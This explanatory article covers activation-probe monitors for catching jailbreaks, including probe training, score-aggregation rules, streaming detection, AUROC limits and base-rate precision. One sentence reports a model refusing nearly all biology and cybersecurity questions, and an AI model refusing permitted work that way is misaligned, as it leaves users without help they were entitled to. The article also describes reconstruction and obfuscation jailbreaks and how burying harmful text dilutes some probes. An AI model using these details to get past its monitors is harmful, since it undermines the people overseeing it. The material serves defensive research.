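# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's activations when attacks are rare and attackers adapt

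## What is an activation-based monitor, and how does it turn a model's internal state into an alarm?

An activation-based monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model (LLM). It reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation, and raises an alarm when they resemble those associated with harmful help. Developers mostly use these monitors against a few severe harms, particularly help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and Google have built them for their production models. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document released with the model) that "newly added activation classifiers" can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

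Developers need monitors because attackers can get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests by finding wordings that still get an answer. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), an Anthropic paper on jailbreak defences, describes two families of jailbreaks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question across the functions of a long computer program and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to write its answer in a private code, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain, because someone building a weapon has many questions to ask.

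Current training methods are not robust enough to remove these weaknesses, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), so Google adds monitors at deployment time. A separate monitor is also more practical, because building the defence into the model itself risks side effects on its ordinary performance and makes later patches harder (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). But adaptive attackers change their attacks in response to monitors, just as they do in response to refusals, so a monitor that catches last month's jailbreaks may well miss the next ones.

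### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the user's prompt, the model's response or the model's activations. A monitor that reads the prompt can stop a request before the model responds, but a harmful question split across a codebase looks harmless until someone puts the pieces together. The response shows what the attacker would receive, but an answer about "food flavorings" makes sense only alongside the prompt that set up the code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore switched to judging the prompt and response together.

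The standard tool for judging prompts and responses is a text classifier, a separate model that reads them and returns a verdict. These classifiers can be accurate, but they are expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running the service, and a classifier as capable as the model it guards could double the total cost.

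An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The activations are the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. Each layer revises every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the word "it" can carry information about what "it" refers to, and vectors late in a prompt can carry a good deal of information about the conversation so far. Meyoyan and Del Corro, in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, treat the activations as a grid of tokens by layers, from which the designer of a classifier picks the useful cells.

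Activation-based monitors assume that a model has to represent what a text is about in order to continue it sensibly, and that a simple classifier can detect this in the activations even though no entry in these vectors is labeled "harmful". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes the relevant structure as often approximately linear for certain concepts. Where that holds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the concept.

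### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every monitor of this sort produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for a service that handles 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless exchanges.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive: 90 | False negative (a miss): 10 |
| **Harmless exchange** | False positive (a false alarm): 10 | True negative: 9,990 |

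The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that raise an alarm, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either, so catching more attacks this way risks more false alarms.

The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are attacks, which here is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. The TPR and FPR don't depend on the base rate, because each is calculated from a single row of the table. Real base rates are probably far below 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic.

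### Building a probe

An activation-based monitor is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Building one starts with labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about constructing biological weapons and half of them harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts from a "constitution" that sets out which content is permissible and which is not. The researchers also transformed the examples using methods such as jailbreak templates, translation into foreign languages and ciphers, so that the training set contained disguised requests as well as plain ones.

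The developer then runs every example through the LLM, whose own weights stay fixed, and collects the activations. For a linear probe, the simplest kind, the score at token $t$ is

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector at that token, $\mathbf{w}$ is a weight vector of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds $b$ to get $z_t$, called the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, +4 becomes 0.98 and −4 becomes 0.02. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the logit measures how far the current vector lies along it.

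Training repeatedly adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to lower the total penalty over the training examples. The penalty for each example is the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ if the label is "harmful" and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is "harmless". Confident mistakes add the most to the total. A harmful example with a logit of −4 adds about 4.02, while one with a logit of +4 adds about 0.02.

Designers differ on which layers to use. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which worked best in their tests, and Kramár and colleagues also used a single layer from the middle of their model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their all-layer probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more.

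Probes also differ in which activations they read within a layer. Most read the residual stream, the running total to which every component of the model adds its output. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports consistently better results from reading the separate outputs of the attention block and the small neural network that follows it. Probes can also be nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation vector through a small neural network before scoring it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) adds a recurrent unit, which carries a compact memory from token to token, so the score at one point can depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

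A trained probe only gives scores, so to make it a monitor, someone has to set the threshold that triggers an alarm. A common way to choose the threshold is to first decide how many false alarms are tolerable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold at which their probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and then counted how many attacks it caught.

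### From many token scores to one verdict

The formula gives a score for every token, and a prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

Suppose that a probe gives every harmless token a logit of −4 and every harmful token a logit of +4, and that the threshold is a combined logit of 0. Consider three texts. One is a prompt of 30 tokens, 20 of which form a harmful passage. Another is a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same 20-token passage buried in the middle. The last is a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens in which a single technical term happens to get a logit of +6. Four common rules give these results:

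| Rule | Short prompt, harmful passage | Long prompt, same passage | Long harmless prompt, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | +1.33, alarm | −3.98, no alarm | −4.00, no alarm |
| Attention weighting (suspicious tokens count 50 times) | +3.92, alarm | −3.27, no alarm | −3.95, no alarm |
| Moving average, then maximum | +4.00, alarm | +4.00, alarm | +1.00, **false alarm** |
| Rolling means of 10 tokens, then maximum | +4.00, alarm | +4.00, alarm | −3.00, no alarm |

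Averaging the token scores works on the short prompt but fails on the long one. The 20 harmful tokens add 80 to the sum and the 9,980 harmless ones subtract 39,920, so the average stays close to −4, which is the average of the harmless tokens alone. The same failure occurred when Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests among whole code repositories. A mean probe missed 99% of the requests, while a probe that took the maximum of rolling means missed 3%.

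An attention probe lets the activations themselves determine how much each token counts. It learns two vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ for importance and $\mathbf{v}$ for harmfulness, and computes a weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)}{\sum_t e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}.$$

This helps, but it is an average, so enough harmless text can still dilute the harmful signal. In the toy example, each harmful token would have to count 499 times as much as a harmless one for the long prompt to reach the threshold. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts missed 88% of the same buried attacks.

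The moving average follows the text along. At each token it takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the new logit and $1-\alpha$ of the previous average:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}.$$

The final score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, three harmful tokens in a row raise the average from −4 to +3, however long the surrounding text is. They averaged probabilities instead of logits, but the idea is the same. They trained the probe as an ordinary mean probe and switched to the moving average only for testing. This switch alone raised the probe's performance from below that of their weakest text classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model, to somewhere between that of the classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

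In the last column of the table, one stray token sets off the alarm because the rule has such a short memory. The maximum of rolling means deals with this by averaging the scores over every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest average. One token at +6 among nine at −4 gives an average of only −3. Kramár and colleagues use this rule with attention weighting inside each ten-token window. Choosing the window length means guessing how short a dangerous passage can be, since five harmful tokens in a window of ten would average exactly 0.

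The best rule for combining scores depends on whether the evidence is spread throughout the text, which suits a mean, or sits in one place, which suits a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules and found attention weighting best overall, with the plain mean close behind and the rolling maximum less consistent. Their task was to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where the verdict often depends on every part of the text.

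Maximum-like rules tend to raise false alarms over individual words. A microbiologist and someone planning a poisoning use many of the same terms, and He and colleagues found that a few such terms could dominate the probe's score even when its training data included plenty of harmless biology. They therefore average the eight highest-scoring windows instead of using only the top one. Because neighbouring windows overlap, a high average doesn't require eight separate suspicious passages. During training, they also penalise fluctuations in the score on harmless examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these changes raised the true-positive rate by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

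### Watching an answer as it appears

The moving average and the rolling mean can both be computed before a text is complete, which makes streaming detection possible. The probe scores each token as the model processes it, in both the prompt and the response, and the service can cut the answer off at the first score above the threshold. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, the score for a harmful request starts near zero and crosses the threshold within 19 tokens. A separate text classifier can also check a response as it grows, but it has to process each new piece of text itself before classifying it, so it runs at least one step behind.

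How quickly the alarm takes effect depends on how the probe is run. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library for running probes on live models, offers two options. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can abort the request before the next token, but the user has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs on a copy of the activations and adds no delay, but some harmful text may reach the user before the alarm takes effect. The operator of an inline probe also has to decide whether to block the text or let it through if the probe doesn't return a score in time.

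Streaming makes training harder because the labels usually cover whole exchanges. For example, two exchanges might open with the same 200 tokens of innocent chemistry homework, after which one moves on to nerve agents and is labelled "harmful", while the other stays with homework and is labelled "harmless". Applying the ordinary penalty at every token pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, since half of the exchanges that begin this way are labelled harmful, even though the opening itself is harmless. A probe that scores harmless text this high would either interrupt innocent students or need a threshold so high that it missed real attacks.

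Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to training that deal with this. They average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that a lone spike counts for little:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

They also weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t a_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}}.$$

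BCE is the binary cross-entropy from before, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest scores. They set $\tau$ to 1.

Suppose the probe gives a harmful exchange an averaged logit of −4 at 200 positions of harmless opening and +4 at 50 positions of harmful content. The opening makes up 80% of the positions but receives about 0.1% of the weight, so rating it harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If a harmless exchange of 250 positions has a single false peak at +4 and the rest at −4, the peak receives about 92% of the weight and the loss is high, at about 4. This matches how the monitor works in deployment, where one crossing of the threshold is enough to end an answer. The probe is also penalized if it scores a harmful exchange low from start to finish. The weights always add up to one, so with every position at −4 they are all equal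 and the loss is again about 4.

On recorded jailbreaks, each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. When the probe is deployed, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token window with a moving average, so the system stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

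A more direct remedy is to collect finer labels. Alfano and colleagues had an LLM divide long conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately, which gave them about a million labelled chunks for training. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating the harmful part of a conversation than probes trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at telling whether the conversation contained any harm at all. Chunk labels therefore seem worth collecting for a service that wants to interrupt only the harmful part.

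### Why a probe costs so little

The LLM has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work this out for a model with 46 layers of width 4,096. A linear probe on all layers takes in 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 numbers per token. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, or about 377,000 operations in total. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters also needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe. A probe on a single layer of the same model would need 8,192 operations, about a million times fewer than the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues report a reduction of similar size for their own single-layer probes.

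On their recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the all-layer probe let through fewer attacks than a small text classifier and almost matched a classifier about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The arithmetic also leaves out how much a probe slows a live service. Alfano and colleagues measured this on Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, running on four GPUs (the processors that run such models) with 64 simultaneous users. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU for the probe, a 25% increase in hardware, cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

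A probe also needs maintenance, because its weights are fitted to the activation vectors of one version of one model. A text classifier doesn't depend on the model in this way, since it works on words, which mean the same whichever model produced them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) raises the question of whether a probe stays valid after the developer changes the model. The developer therefore has to retest the probe after each update, and may have to retrain it.

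## What does a ROC curve show about a probe, and what does a high AUROC hide?

One probe may catch more attacks than another only because its threshold is lower, so comparing their true-positive and false-positive rates at one threshold each is unreliable. Researchers therefore plot each probe's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at all thresholds, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They often summarize the curve with a single number, the area under it (AUROC).

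### Drawing the curve

Suppose a probe scores four attacks and five harmless exchanges, with these logits:

| Logit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | attack | harmless | attack | attack | harmless | harmless | attack | harmless | harmless |

With the threshold above 5, nothing raises an alarm and both rates are 0. As the threshold drops past one score at a time, the curve moves up by a quarter on the TPR axis for each attack it passes and right by a fifth on the FPR axis for each harmless exchange. The curve ends in the top right corner, where every exchange raises an alarm.

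Each harmless exchange adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is one fifth wide, and its height is the share of attacks that score higher than that exchange. The heights here are 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same answer: there are 20 ways to pair an attack with a harmless exchange, and the attack has the higher score in 15 of them. In general,

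$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du = P(S_{\text{attack}} > S_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $u$ is the FPR, the two $S$ are the scores of a randomly chosen attack and a randomly chosen harmless exchange, and ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that a random attack outscores a random harmless exchange 95% of the time.

### Why only the left edge is usable

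An operator has to pick one threshold and accept its false alarms. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, an FPR of 10% means 100,000 false alarms a day, 1% means 10,000 and 0.1% means 1,000. Most of the ROC curve describes thresholds that no such service would use. The part with an FPR below 1% covers a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A probe that caught no attacks in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

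A standard textbook model shows how quickly detection can fall off. Let the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the attack scores follow the same bell curve shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random attack score and a random harmless score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at FPR } f = \Phi\big(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big),$$

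where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 requires $d = 2.33$. Keeping the FPR to 1% requires a threshold of 2.33 as well, which is the middle of the attack distribution, so the probe misses half the attacks. At an FPR of 0.1% the threshold rises to 3.09 and the TPR drops to 22%. At 0.01% it is 8%. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, the same model gives only 83%, 58% and 33% at these three settings.

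Real scores need not follow two equal bell curves, and probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how well they detect attacks. One probe might rank 90% of attacks above every harmless exchange but score the other 10% like harmless text. Its AUROC would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Another might rank every attack above 95% of harmless exchanges but below the remaining 5%, perhaps questions from working microbiologists. Its AUROC would also be 0.95.

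| FPR | Equal bell curves | Blind to 10% of attacks | 5% of harmless exchanges score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 90% | 0% |

*Share of attacks caught by three imaginary probes, each with an AUROC of 0.95.*

The last probe is the best of the three at an FPR of 10% and useless at 1%.

### Measures for low false-positive rates

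The most direct alternative is to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as the main measure, with AUROC as a supplement. It gives operators the information they need, but it is noisy because a handful of harmless examples determine the threshold. In a test with 750 harmless requests, the seven or eight that score highest determine the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and the test is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

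A partial area is steadier because it averages over a range of thresholds. Alfano and colleagues use the area $A$ under the part of the curve where the FPR is below $\alpha = 0.1$, and rescale it so that chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1:

$$\text{pAUROC}_{10} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{A - \alpha^2/2}{\alpha - \alpha^2/2}\right).$$

The three hypothetical probes score about 0.84, 0.95 and 0.74. These scores separate the probes, but nine tenths of the FPR range they cover still lies between 1% and 10%.

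Cunningham, Peng and colleagues went further in their 2025 study of cheap monitors and put the FPR on a logarithmic scale, from 0.001 to 0.1. Scaled so that perfect detection gives 1, this log-spaced AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{\text{TPR}(u)}{u}\,du,$$

which is the average TPR over the range when every tenfold change in FPR counts equally. FPRs from 0.1% to 1% now supply half the score. The imaginary probes get 0.51, 0.90 and 0.15, and a probe that scores at random gets about 0.02. The researchers chose this measure because performance at low FPRs decides whether a classifier is fit for production. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable there and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. The range is still generous, since half the score comes from FPRs between 1% and 10%, and nothing below 0.1% counts.

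The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on ten or fewer examples of spam. Adding many examples of ordinary mail raised the average AUROC on an unfamiliar set of text messages by 0.012 but lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by 3.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment, adding synthetic spam raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR by 10.4 points.

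Alfano and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared their probe with three text classifiers on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUROC (0.962, against 0.948 to 0.957 for the classifiers) but the lowest partial area (0.867, against 0.877 to 0.893). Its lead in AUROC therefore came from FPRs above 10%, although the gaps are small enough that chance may account for some of them.

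### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-spaced AUROC to measure how large a text classifier must be to match a monitor that reuses the guarded model's computations. All their monitors process only the prompt. Sharing computation is simple in this case because the monitor and the guarded model process exactly the same text, and prompts account for most of the tokens that a service processes.

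About 4,000 of the attacks in the test were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of which were not in the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that had drawn a harmful response, written by human red-teamers (people hired or invited to test a system by attacking it). The harmless examples included OR-Bench, a collection of innocent prompts that look suspicious, so the researchers expected far more false alarms than on ordinary traffic.

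Besides the mean and moving-average probes, they tested two costlier designs. A suffix probe appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token. The other design keeps the guarded model's computations up to the final layer and retrains only that layer as a classifier. The comparison came out as follows, from best to worst:

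| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the guarded model's |
|---|---|
| Full-size text classifier | 100% |
| One retrained layer | about 4% |
| Large text classifier | 25% |
| Medium text classifier | 9% |
| Moving-average probe and suffix probe (about equal) | 0.1% and 3% |
| Small text classifier | 2% |
| Smallest text classifier | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% |

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The retrained layer performed only slightly better than the large text classifier, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on that.

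The single retrained layer also did much better on the test than you would expect from its loss on data similar to its training data. Fully trained classifiers with similar test results had a much lower loss on such data. According to the researchers, this is because a monitor built on a larger model copes better with unfamiliar attacks.

These rankings apply to a fixed set of attacks. The red-teamers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these monitors, and the researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse against attackers who target them directly.

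### How many attacks probes catch at 1%

Probes with a high AUROC can still miss most positives at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 probes for high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six test datasets that differed considerably from the synthetic training data. This matched text classifiers built on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At an FPR of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best text classifier, Llama-3.3-70B prompted with a written instruction, caught 55%. The probe used activations from the same model.

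Two equal bell curves with an AUROC of 0.91 would give a detection rate of 33%. The probe did somewhat better than that but still missed more than half the cases. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text classifiers could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. At FPRs of 20% to 40%, the probes caught far more, which could be useful if an alarm only sends the conversation to a second monitor.

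In a post about the paper, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that training on 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the mean AUROC to 0.94, and that training on 256 raised it above 0.97. Because they report this gain in AUROC, it is hard to tell how much the 43% would change.

The AUROC may not carry over to another model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attention probe that reached 0.996 on text like its training data but only 0.755 on one of McKenzie and colleagues' test datasets, where the original probe had scored about 0.96.

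Later probes catch more at strict thresholds, though on different tasks. The cybersecurity probe that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026 caught 80.2% of harmful conversations while flagging 0.98% of harmless ones. The conversations were long sessions in which a model worked as an agent. The three text classifiers caught between 40% and 73% of the harmful ones at roughly comparable thresholds. The probe was less accurate on individual chunks of a conversation, catching 65.0% of harmful chunks and flagging 1.59% of harmless ones at the same setting. The all-layer probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did better, missing about 1.4% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, but the harmless examples in that test were everyday chats.

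### A large gain near the ceiling

A high AUROC can hide a lot of room for improvement. In April 2026, He and colleagues published a streaming probe and compared it with the probe design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues on biological-weapons conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B. The new probe raised average AUROC only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but it raised log-spaced AUROC from 65.35% to 82.15%.

He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in the TPR at an FPR of 1% over a probe with an AUROC of 97.40%, which implies that this probe missed at least a quarter of the attacks at that FPR. Their wording leaves open whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. It may well be in points, since the 16.80% rise they report in log-spaced AUROC is. The new TPR can't exceed 100%, so the old one was at most 74% if the gain is relative and at most 64% if it is in points.

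These averages combine two very different tests. The first mixes about 7,000 recorded jailbreaks with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, and the new probe's log-spaced AUROC on it was 96.00%. The second contains only biology conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and the new probe scored 68.29% on it. A version of the rolling-means probe that Google's researchers developed dropped from 93.41% on the first test to 19.58% on the second.

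Changing only the harmless examples can make a difference this large. In experiments on chemical weapons, He and colleagues kept the attacks the same and changed the harmless text. The new probe's log-spaced AUROC was 99.87% when the harmless text was science questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and 68.00% when it was harmless chemistry questions that real users had asked a chatbot.

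## If attacks are rare, how many alarms are real?

A monitor's precision is the chance that an alarm is real. It depends on the base rate of attacks as well as the TPR and FPR, so it can be very low when attacks are rare, even if the monitor is excellent.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of exchanges are attacks. The monitor raises a real alarm on a fraction $\pi\,\text{TPR}$ of all exchanges and a false alarm on a fraction $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms:

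$$\text{precision} = P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real. The invented service from the first section had 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless exchanges, and its monitor had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. The monitor raised 90 real alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision was 90%. If there were only one attack, we should expect the same monitor to raise 0.9 real alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of about 8%.

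The sum is easier to do in odds. Dividing real alarms by false alarms gives

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{alarm})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The odds that an alarm is real equal the prior odds of an attack (the odds before anyone looks at the monitor) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.001 = 900. Prior odds of 1 to 100 become 9 to 1 after an alarm. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become only 0.09 to 1, or about 11 false alarms for each real one.

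Once a monitor catches 90% of attacks, any large improvement in its likelihood ratio has to come from a lower FPR. Its TPR can rise by at most a ninth, but its FPR can fall tenfold or a hundredfold.

This is often hard to see in test results because test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors, which reads records of the agent's tool calls, had an AUROC of 0.879, a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 19%. About half of their test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms would be right. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be right, and at 0.1% the figure would be 0.4%.

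### Axelsson's argument

Intrusion detection systems, which search a computer system's logs or network traffic for signs of a break-in, have the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit their usefulness more than missed intrusions do. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

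He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and about two dozen users that writes about a million audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

Suppose the installation has a perfect detection rate and an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Its precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is

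$$\frac{2\times10^{-5}}{2\times10^{-5} + 0.99998\times10^{-5}} \approx 0.67.$$

If the detector catches every attack, two thirds of its alarms are real. (The 1999 paper prints this as "0.66%", which the journal version corrects to 66%.) With a more realistic TPR of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision far more, to about 2% even if the detector catches every attack.

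Axelsson thought that people would stop responding long before that point. He treated every ten records as one event, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. An FPR of 1 in 1,000 then means about 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones. The installation's one security officer might have time to investigate them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore them. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

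He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, rather than with the number of harmless events. He assumed the base rate and called such probabilities subjective, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess. If intrusions were ten times as common, the detector that catches all of them with an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would still have a precision of only 17%.

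### The same sum for a chat service

Consider a monitor on a chat service with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%, which is about the share of production traffic that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' full system flags. Its likelihood ratio is 1,800. For every million exchanges, it would produce these alarms:

| Base rate | Attacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
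| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

In the middle row, catching every attack would raise precision from 15% to 17%. Halving the FPR would raise it to 26%.

An operator may not know the monitor's TPR or FPR on live traffic, but can always count the alarms. The flag rate is the denominator of Bayes' formula, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\text{flag rate}} \le \frac{\pi}{\text{flag rate}},$$

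because the TPR can't exceed 1. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor flags one in 1,000, at most a tenth of the alarms can be real, however good the monitor is. There simply aren't enough attacks to go round.

This bound can be very low. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the model's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the flag rate were 5% and one session in 10,000 were an attack, no more than 0.2% of the alarms could be real. The flag rate was much higher in some domains. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If a classifier flags everything in a domain, its precision equals the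 domain's base rate of attacks, and an alarm shows only that the query is in that domain.

### Real base rates of misuse

Nobody has published a reliable base rate for jailbreaks on a public chat service. The figures that laboratories do publish mostly measure something else.

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a mistake that left Anthropic's blocking classifiers for them off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human turn for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate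 red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual uses.

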